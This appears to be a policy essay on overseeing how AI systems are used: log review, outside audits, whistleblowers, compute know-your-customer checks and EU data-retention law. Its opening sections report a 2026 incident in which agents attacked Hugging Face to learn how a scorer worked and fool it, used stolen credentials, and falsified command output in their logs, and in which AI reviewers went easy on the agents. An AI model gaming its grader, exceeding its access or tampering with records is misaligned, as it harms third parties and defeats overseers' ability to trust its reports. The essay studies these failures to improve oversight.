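Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) later reconstructed the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Over six days at OpenAI, they examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

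The transcripts also contained evidence of motive. Many agents had received impossible problems and had already worked out how to generate the expected answers. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had reached those answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's report, published on the same day, describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. The two accounts differ even though the agents had written down much of their reasoning. Human users rarely do that, so their motives will usually be harder to establish.

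The record was also incomplete. Wijk and colleagues believed they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and some agents had also exchanged files elsewhere. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents, so outsiders have to rely on a summary to judge how far the instructions contributed to the attack.

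The agents had altered some of the evidence too. In about 7% of the transcripts, they made the record show one command while the computer ran another. In one trial, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious examples but could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read, which is hard to reconcile with the altered results in the transcripts it supplied. Forethought wants logs that executives cannot edit. The agents working for those executives must not be able to edit them either.

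### AI systems as reviewers

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so people could not have read them all in six days. Wijk and colleagues had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, and used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits. Any law requiring review of large logs would probably depend on AI in the same way.

Some evidence suggests that AI reviewers work. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 detected many cases of cheating. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that a model's reasoning may reveal an intention that its final answer hides, because developers reward the model mainly for the answer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are consistent with this explanation, since they put much effort into falsifying their actions but little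 into falsifying their reasoning.

OpenAI also took an AI reviewer that it offers to customers and tested it on runs from the attack. It found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But a test that uses only runs known to be bad can't measure false alarms, which cause most of the trouble on a large service.

The AI reviewers in the Hugging Face investigation made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the AI analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Fortune (2026).

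More worryingly, the reviewers tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with an innocent description. The AI reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. A reviewer with this tendency could be useless for detecting misuse by a chief executive, because it might treat the chief executive's own approval as a sign that nothing was wrong.

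GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, as about 5% of the agents were copies of it. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. The danger is greater if someone has planted a secret loyalty in a model. Forethought warns that a whole AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems, and that workforce might include the reviewers.

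Adding more reviewers of the same kind would not help. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of misuse will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent. But two copies of a model that is secretly loyal to the chief executive could both ignore all of the chief executive's misuse and still catch 90% of everyone else's. They would probably also pass an ordinary test, because their loyalty would not stop them from reporting a stranger's wrongdoing.

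A model from a different developer is less likely to share the loyalty, but using one would mean showing one company's logs to another company's system. People could also read a random sample of the sessions that the AI reviewers had cleared. At the 5% rate used earlier, they would probably miss a single order. But passing a hidden loyalty from one generation of models to the next is likely to take many sessions, so they would have a much better chance of seeing at least one of them.

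## Can outside auditors check what companies report?

A developer can review its own logs carefully and still tell regulators very little about what it found. The staff who write a risk report choose what to measure and how to word the results, and their managers usually read it before any official does. A report can therefore mislead even if every sentence in it is true, and its writers may also make honest mistakes. Investors face the same problem with company accounts, so the law makes listed companies hire outside accountants to examine their books. Auditors of AI companies would do similar work, but their findings would depend on what the company lets them see.

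### What each kind of access can test

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) objects that outside auditors of leading AI models could mostly just send questions and read the answers. It argues that auditors should also be able to examine a model's inner workings and read the company's records of how it trained and tested the model. The paper is mainly concerned with faults in the model. An auditor who wants to know who has been giving the model orders also needs the usage logs.

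| Access | What an auditor can test | What the auditor may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model | Whether it refuses a dangerous request | A hidden objective |
| The model's internals and training data | Whether someone trained it towards a hidden objective | Who ordered that training |
| Company documents and staff | Whether the company followed its own rules, and whether its evidence supports its report | Anything that nobody wrote down or mentioned |
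| Raw usage logs | Who gave which instructions, and when | Use on systems that keep no log |

Companies have already granted some of this access voluntarily. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. OpenAI went further by letting the investigators of the Hugging Face attack read transcripts of what its agents did.

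A company can still fool an auditor who has plenty of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) grades audits by how much confidence they justify, from a time-limited check of one system to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. METR conceded in 2025 that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

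### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed public example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

METR's staff worked on the question from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. The audit therefore relied mainly on documents and interviews with staff.

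METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main measure, a score combining many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

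Interviews alone would have given a different impression. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for a training run to finish.

Public data would have misled METR in the other direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that, from released models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos class, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The scores of unreleased models make that hard to believe. METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which is some evidence that the access changed the result.

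Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could still tell readers that something was missing and whether a finding depended on it.

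Anthropic also dropped a planned check partway through. METR was going to examine how the company divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer, but had not yet reached a conclusion, Bot Mutiny reports. This may be the most disappointing part of the episode for anyone worried about who directs AI, because the company being audited was able to remove one of the things Forethought most wants outsiders to see.

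Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full, unredacted assessment on November 27. Anthropic refused a week later. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote on the company's behalf that the material was too sensitive to share, and acknowledged that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), in a letter of the same title, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to withhold it from a committee that would read it in private. That seems right, as long as the committee can keep the copy secure. Mowshowitz would like the US Congress to subpoena the full assessment, which would not require Anthropic's agreement.

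### Two of Anthropic's risk reports

METR reviewed what Anthropic wrote about the risks of automated research in its February 2026 risk report, and found in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

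With the August report, METR could compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote in private. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, according to Brinsa, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

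Anthropic's sentence was accurate if the figure was 1.97, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Nobody could have worked that out from the public wording, and the correction came about three months later.

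Auditors can check some claims only through a practical test. They can't confirm that a company's monitoring would catch a rogue agent or employee just by reading about it. David Rein's attack on Anthropic's monitoring was one such test. Later in the year, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring and also found new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified the fixes, so the public still has to take the company's word for them.

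### Audits required by law

METR went into Anthropic by invitation. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 won't depend on one.

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill that would also require regular risk reports, contains two kinds of check. In one, every developer that had to file those reports would have to hire an outside auditor each year to examine whether it had followed its own safety framework. The developer and the auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment could not depend on the findings. This audit would catch a company that broke its own commitments, but a company that had committed to very little could pass easily.

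Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough, including those for internal use. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. The verifier would have a right of access to unredacted records, systems and staff. It would have to describe any material limit on what it could see, so the government would learn if a company refused to let it examine how computing was divided.

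Under the bill, companies could still redact what they published, but they would have to justify each redaction, keep the redacted text for at least five years and send the Under Secretary of Commerce a full copy. That would remove the worst feature of the Anthropic case, in which no official was entitled to see what the company had cut. The clause on annual audits needs work, though, because it appears to give officials only the redacted report.

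A verifier would lose its licence if the models it had assessed turned out to have inadequate safeguards. It could keep the licence if it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to carry out. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems, though they might protect themselves by recommending every precaution they can think of.

It is less clear that anyone can do the job the bill describes. The verifier would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about audits that the science can't yet support. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make safety claims that an auditor could cleanly prove or disprove. Cotra works at METR,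 but the essay gives a personal view.

That is a serious objection to certifying that a model is safe, but a much weaker one to auditing who uses it. An auditor with the right records can check whether 40 people had access to the model, or whether anyone switched off the logging in October, without settling any deep question about AI.

Senator Mark Warner has proposed having the government do the checking. His Secure AI Act would require companies to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a model's weights and the software needed to run it at least 21 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The NSA could advise the company but not block the release. It would learn what the model can do, but not how the company's staff had been using it. The requirement would apparently not apply to models that are never released.

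### Evaluators inside companies

An auditor who visits once a year sees what the company has prepared for the visit. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and in November he proposed that Congress require evaluators inside AI companies. Six METR employees now have workspace and equipment at Anthropic and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Evaluators who work inside a company can ask follow-up questions and may hear about projects that aren't in any of the documents.

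Amodei compared these evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This is the most important difference from banking, where supervisors have legal authority and the bank can't remove them. Anthropic also keeps the right to require redactions.

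Voluntary arrangements are unreliable because companies can refuse access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A law like the one Amodei proposes could fix this, but only if a regulator chose the evaluators and the company could not dismiss them.

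Leading AI companies have also proposed an industry body to oversee safety standards, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects their records and can fine or expel them. The law firm King & Spalding mentions reports that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has discussed the idea with the industry.

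A body funded by the whole industry could pay well enough to attract experts, and no single company could end its access. FINRA is such a body, but it has thousands of member firms, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Only a handful of companies train frontier models. If they controlled an AI version's rules and budget, they might all prefer not to let it read the instructions their executives give to unreleased models. So it would need a strong public regulator to supervise it.

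### Pay, staff and secrets

An auditor that wants the same client next year has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee doesn't depend on this year's findings. METR avoided the most obvious form of this problem by taking no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, although it accepted free use of the company's models. It has other funding, including about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate. The FRONTIER Act would let the largest developers choose their own licensed verifiers. A regulator could instead assign the verifier and bill the company.

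Personal ties and job prospects can also influence auditors. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to stand aside under the standards that apply to accountants. During the Anthropic assessment, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

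People who design the rules also take jobs at AI companies and regulators. Since working on the Carnegie report on California's law, one of Ziosi's co-authors has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the companies' summaries, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. None of these moves is improper, and a regulator needs people who understand the technology. But an auditor who hopes to work for a company may hesitate to embarrass it, so a waiting period before such moves would be sensible.

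Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, but verification may take fewer people than one might expect. The Anthropic assessment took about 27 weeks of one person's time. If verifiers had to complete four studies of that size for every six-monthly report on each of five companies, they would do 40 studies a year. That would take about 1,100 weeks of work, or roughly 24 people working 46 weeks each. Reading usage logs would add more work, perhaps a great deal. Finding 24 qualified people whom the AI companies haven't already hired is probably the harder problem.

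Auditors also need a security clearance to examine classified military and intelligence uses of AI. The executive branch grants clearances and can withdraw them, so a president could exclude an auditor who was investigating the president's own use of AI. The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness, because a Commerce Department official would license the verifiers and could revoke their licences. The bill lists the grounds for revocation, so a verifier could argue in court that none of them applied. But one of the grounds is that a verifier's methods have become obsolete, and AI changes so fast that an official could claim this about almost any verifier.

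Auditors also become targets for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to its account for using public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by accident. That attempt failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either case. An organisation holding the logs of several frontier developers would attract much more determined attackers. The FRONTIER Act would let companies impose security rules on their auditors, which for the annual audits could include requiring them to work on the premises and restricting their notes. Those precautions are reasonable, but they would make it harder for auditors to prove later what they had seen.

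### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about something the auditor never saw, such as a document that managers withheld, a system that keeps no log, or the real reason for dropping a planned check. An employee can also report that an auditor saw a problem and left it out of its findings, and so can the auditor's own staff.

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. They must share these reports with their officers and directors every quarter, but not with an officer or director, such as the chief executive, whom the report accuses.

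However, the law protects only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed the chief executive using an unreleased model for a private project might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected breaches of the law. That might not help if the project was alarming but legal. Outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, don't fit the definition of a covered employee either.

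The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary, who would have to review every report from a developer but could choose whether to review anyone else's. That gets the priorities backwards when the developer's leaders are the problem. A report from someone inside the company could also give an auditor the name and date needed to search a very large log.

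## What compute and customer identity checks can reveal

Risk reports, audits and whistleblowers depend on information from inside an AI company. If the company rents its chips, the firm that owns them keeps separate billing records, which the AI company's executives can't edit. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes using these records as a warning system for the US government, modelled on the checks that banks make on their clients.

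### How the checks would work

The scheme would apply only to customers who used at least as much computing power as it took to train the leading models of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so only a handful of customers would have qualified at the time. Officials would revise the threshold regularly, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less.

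A compute provider would collect the customer's registration documents and the names of its directors and senior managers. It would also identify the *beneficial owners*, the people who control a company or own at least 25% of it, directly or through other companies. It would check these details against government registries and ask in general terms what the computing was for. Egan and Heim suggest warning customers when they reach 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

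The provider would keep most of this information and would report a customer to the Commerce Department only if the customer fitted a "high-risk" profile, for example because it was on a sanctions list, had strong ties to a hostile country or could not explain where its money came from. A customer could also fit the profile if it requested far more computing than the best current models needed.

Most of these warning signs point to foreign adversaries. Identity checks are good at finding unknown customers, but the people Forethought worries about most are among the best known in the industry. The chief executive in its example, who wants a secretly loyal AI workforce, runs a well-known company with well-known investors and would pass nearly every check. Only the size of an order might attract attention.

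Some AI companies also own their chips, so no outside firm bills them. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies could keep the same records of their own computing, but they think the government would probably need new legal authority to require it.

A few months later, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) set out a wider role for compute providers. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises that role as securer, record-keeper, verifier and enforcer. A cloud company would therefore tell the government who its customers were and also help apply AI rules to them.

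### The 2024 draft rule and the turn to China

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programs, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*. Cloud companies would also have had to report any transaction they knew of with a foreign person that could result in training a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* adds that a company could not avoid this duty through wilful blindness.

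The Commerce Department's proposed rule on identifying cloud customers would have applied to foreign customers large and small. It would not have helped anyone learn about powerful Americans, because its identification programs and reports both concerned foreigners. The rule never took effect, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. President Trump has since revoked one of the two executive orders behind it.

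The U.S. government has concentrated instead on keeping China from using American chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security did not treat cloud computing as an export, so a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip might still rent one. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to let the bureau regulate such rentals, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. The think tank IAPS supports such regulation, but its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly.

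While that bill was waiting, the bureau issued a rule of its own, in force since November 19, 2026. A seller now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The bureau says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS 2026). The rule requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any "direct or indirect ownership or control" from the embargoed countries (quoted in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026)). This is a kind of know-your-customer duty, but its purpose is to find companies tied to those countries.

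The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The Chip Security Act, another bill, would require exporters to have a way to check whether anyone has diverted their chips to a forbidden country. One method is to send a chip a signal and time the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light. Another method is to inspect the site. But the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* may give a smuggler time to hide the evidence.

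In November, Congress was still negotiating the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Even if Congress passed all these bills, a location check would show only where a chip was, and customer checks would still concern foreign adversaries.

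### Why a provider can hardly miss a training run

Large training runs are the easiest activity for compute records to reveal. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula, which it takes from Heim and colleagues, for the computing that a customer has used:

operations = peak speed of a chip × utilisation × seconds of use × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the customer gets. Suppose each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, utilisation is 40%, and the customer trains a model for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip then performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. The customer needs about 32,000 chips to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which California and New York classify a model as "frontier".

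At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $139 million. Customers usually negotiate orders of this size with a sales team, and they want the chips close together with very fast connections between them. Spreading the run over a full year would not hide it either, because it would still need nearly 8,000 chips.

The formula needs only facts that the provider already has for billing, so nobody has to look at the customer's code or data. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that providers report each customer's total twice a year to the bureau or an accredited auditor, with billing records as evidence. Regulators could use these totals to check developers' own reports. If a company told regulators it was not training anything large, but its supplier had just billed it for 32,000 closely connected chips, officials would have reason to question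 the company's claim.

### Why the same records say little about use

Running a finished model takes far less computing. A common rule of thumb is two operations per token for each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model). Suppose a model uses 200 billion parameters for each token, and the police officer's request for profiles of protesters involves 10,000 tokens. The request would take 4 × 10¹⁵ operations, or about ten seconds on one of the chips above.

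| Activity | Operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Training run on 32,000 chips for 90 days | 10²⁶ | 100% |
| 10,000 AI agents, each producing 50 tokens a second for a year | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6% |
| A million requests like the officer's | 4 × 10²¹ | 0.004% |
| The officer's request | 4 × 10¹⁵ | one part in 25 billion |

Based on these rough figures, a plotter could probably run 10,000 AI agents continuously for a year and stay far below a compute threshold designed for training, though agents that read long documents would use more compute. The agents would need only a small share of a large AI company's chips, so the company's total bill and number of chips would not need to change much.

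A popular chatbot would exceed the threshold, since 8,000 chips running a model all year perform as many operations as the training run. But the compute provider's customer would be the company that operates the chatbot, so the provider's records would identify that company but not the chatbot's users.

Officials could set the limit by number of chips instead of total operations. The November rule on China does something close to this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second scores 16,000, so the limit is about 750 such chips. Those chips would need more than ten years to complete the training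 run in the table. A limit of this kind can therefore cover organisations that only run models, which Egan and Heim left out of their proposal.

If such a limit applied to everyone, it would give officials a list of organisations with access to a lot of AI. The list might be useful, especially if a ministry or a private security firm appeared on it unexpectedly. But most of the organisations on it would be doing ordinary business, and officials could not tell from the list alone which ones were exceptions.

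Officials would need some evidence of what a customer's computing is for. A provider can see the type and number of chips, how they are connected and how long they run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software can use such metadata to distinguish training from other work, though less accurately when a customer spreads the training over several providers. Telling one use of a finished model from another is much harder. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests looking for unusual patterns in tasks that are both prone to misuse and very demanding, such as searching software for security flaws. However, a bank's security team and a criminal gang may both search the same software, and they would use their chips equally heavily.

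Cloud companies could learn more by looking at content. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* describes a system for services where the cloud company also supplies the model. Software would screen the traffic and keep a log for inspection only when a precise filter found signs of a particular misuse, such as work on a pathogen. Such a filter might detect work on a pathogen, but planning a coup has no comparably distinctive signs. Some providers also sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data.

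Egan and Heim mention that identity checks could also hinder an AI agent that had escaped its developer's control and might try to rent chips to run copies of itself. This benefit looks more important after the summer of 2026. If every large customer had to prove that it was a real legal entity with identifiable owners, the agent would have to deceive or recruit a person. The checks wouldn't stop an agent that needed only a few chips, or one that broke into someone else's computers.

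### Identity checks by model providers

A customer's verified name is more useful to a company that can also read the customer's requests. Anthropic requires organisations to apply for access to Claude Mythos, and OpenAI has trusted-access programs for people who need help with sensitive work. Both let the company give a security tester answers that it would refuse to give a stranger.

When a customer applies for access, the provider can check that the organisation exists, that the applicant works there and that the work is plausible. A tester hired to attack a bank's systems could also show the provider the contract, so the provider could confirm that the bank authorised the attack, which it could not do from the usage log alone. The records the provider keeps afterwards depend on its retention terms, and Anthropic's cybersecurity program usually does not allow zero data retention.

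The checks also make it easier to connect suspicious sessions. Suppose a company investigates anyone with at least two flagged sessions. A criminal who can open ten accounts under false names can make one dangerous request from each, and no account will get a second flag. If each account needs a separate verified identity, the criminal has to buy or steal ten identities, and each purchase or theft is another chance to get caught.

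An identity check verifies the applicant, who may be acting for somebody else. A provider could confirm that a user is a police officer and still not know that the chief had ordered the officer by phone to compile profiles. Trusted-access programs also tend to place the fewest restrictions on established institutions, because they can most easily prove that they are respectable. A company that relaxes a model's refusals for a powerful customer has more reason to log what that customer does.

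Extending these checks to everyone would be a mistake. *Beyond Training* observes that checks on training cover a few large customers and long jobs, while checks on use must handle huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software. It also says the privacy problem is more serious for use than for training. A chat linked to a name may reveal a person's illness, which is more sensitive than the business plan a company reveals when its name is linked to a 90-day training run. A provider can avoid most of that harm by verifying only those who want a restricted model.

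### What banks have learned

Banking is the usual model for these schemes, but in some ways it is a discouraging one. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, according to figures that Egan and Heim cite. FinCEN, the Treasury office that enforces the rules and analyses the institutions' reports, had a 2024 budget of $229 million, including funding for 350 staff. The institutions' compliance spending was therefore well over 100 times FinCEN's budget.

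The costs are easier to measure than the results, because successful money laundering goes undetected. The number of reports is a poor measure of success. A bank risks a fine if it fails to report a criminal but risks little by reporting an innocent customer, so it has an incentive to report too much. Financial firms now file millions of reports a year. If FinCEN's 350 staff divided up just one million, each would read about 2,900. Other agencies can search the reports too, but many reports will be useful only if an investigator already has a name to look up.

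A scheme limited to huge training runs would avoid this problem. If it covered 50 customers, one official could read all their files, and the cost of a thorough check would be trivial compared with a bill of $139 million. Checks on everyone who uses a model would be much more like those in banking. At $1 a person, verifying a billion users would cost $1 billion, not including the cost of reading any reports.

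American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports increased sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers who wanted to avoid attention split their money into smaller amounts, a practice called *structuring*.

An AI developer could try to hide the size of a training run by dividing it among several cloud companies, but it would lose some of the fast connections that make training efficient. Running a model is much easier to divide, because separate requests can be processed in different places. To detect a customer who divides work this way, cloud companies would have to compare their records. Egan and Heim warn that antitrust law might restrict this, and suggest a cryptographic method that lets two companies identify their shared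 customers without revealing the rest.

Shell companies are harder to check because they exist mainly on paper, and a bank that looks into one may learn only the name of another. In January 2024, companies had to start telling FinCEN who ultimately owned them, a requirement Egan and Heim hoped would also help compute providers. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. A cloud company can still ask an American customer for its owners' names, but it can't count on a government register to confirm the answer.

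An identity scheme can also acquire new purposes. Banks began identifying the owners of business accounts to help catch money launderers and terrorists. In November 2026, FinCEN proposed changing what banks collect about these owners. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) says the changes concern immigration status and how often banks collect the information. A register of people who use powerful AI could change in the same way. A government that wanted to watch its opponents would find such a register more useful than a list of chip orders.

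## What telecommunications data retention shows about keeping everyone's records

In 2006, after terrorist bombings in Madrid and London, the European Union ordered phone and internet companies to store details of every customer's calls, emails and internet sessions in case some proved useful later. That law is the closest precedent for making AI companies log every request. The EU's highest court annulled it eight years later, and the dispute since then has produced a legal test for such records and some evidence on whether they help solve crimes.

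### The 2006 directive

The Data Retention Directive covered only metadata. Companies had to record who contacted whom, when, for how long and with what equipment, and where a mobile phone was when it made a call. It did not let them keep what people said or wrote. Each country chose a storage period between six months and two years. The companies held the records, and the police could ask for them in specific cases, under rules that each country wrote.

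Digital Rights Ireland, a campaign group, challenged the law in August 2006 over the records of its own mobile phone. More than 11,000 people joined a similar case in Austria, where the constitutional court observed that retention almost exclusively affected people who had done nothing to justify it. Both cases reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which explained in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) that metadata taken as a whole can reveal a person's habits, movements and social circle. Storing it therefore interferes with privacy, even if the information isn't sensitive and no one is inconvenienced.

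A government can justify such an interference if the purpose is important enough, and the Court accepted that fighting serious crime was. But it found that the directive went beyond what was strictly necessary, according to the CJEU press release *The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid* (2014). The directive covered everybody, including people with no connection to any crime. It did not require a court or other independent body to approve requests for the data, and it gave no criteria for choosing a retention period between six months and two years.

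In the directive's favour, the Court held that it did not destroy the essence of the right to privacy, because the ban on storing content kept the authorities from learning what people had said. A law that required AI companies to store prompts would not have that defence, because prompts are content.

### What the Court allows now

Many national retention laws survived the annulment, and governments defended them one by one. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), a case about Swedish and British laws, the CJEU held that a country may not keep everyone's location data and traffic data (records of who contacted whom, when and how) to fight crime, even serious crime. It may keep data on particular people or places if objective evidence connects them to serious crime. A court or independent body must normally give approval before the police open the records.

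Governments objected that nobody knows in advance whose records will matter. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court made several exceptions. The largest allows a country that faces a genuine and serious threat to its national security to order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data for a limited time.

In *SpaceNet* (2022), the Court considered whether a law that required keeping everyone's records could be lawful if the storage period was short. Germany had cut the period to ten weeks for traffic data and four weeks for location data, and had left out emails. The Court still rejected the law because a few weeks of such data can reveal a great deal about someone's life.

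The Court was more lenient in the *Hadopi* case (2024), named after a French agency that warned people who shared copyrighted works online. A country may now keep everyone's IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, to investigate any crime. But companies must store them in "watertight" separation from other data so that nobody can use them to build a profile. After these rulings, the rules look roughly like this:

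| Data | Whose data a country may keep | Purpose that can justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Names and contact details of subscribers | Everyone's | Any crime |
| IP addresses, strictly separated from other data | Everyone's | Any crime |
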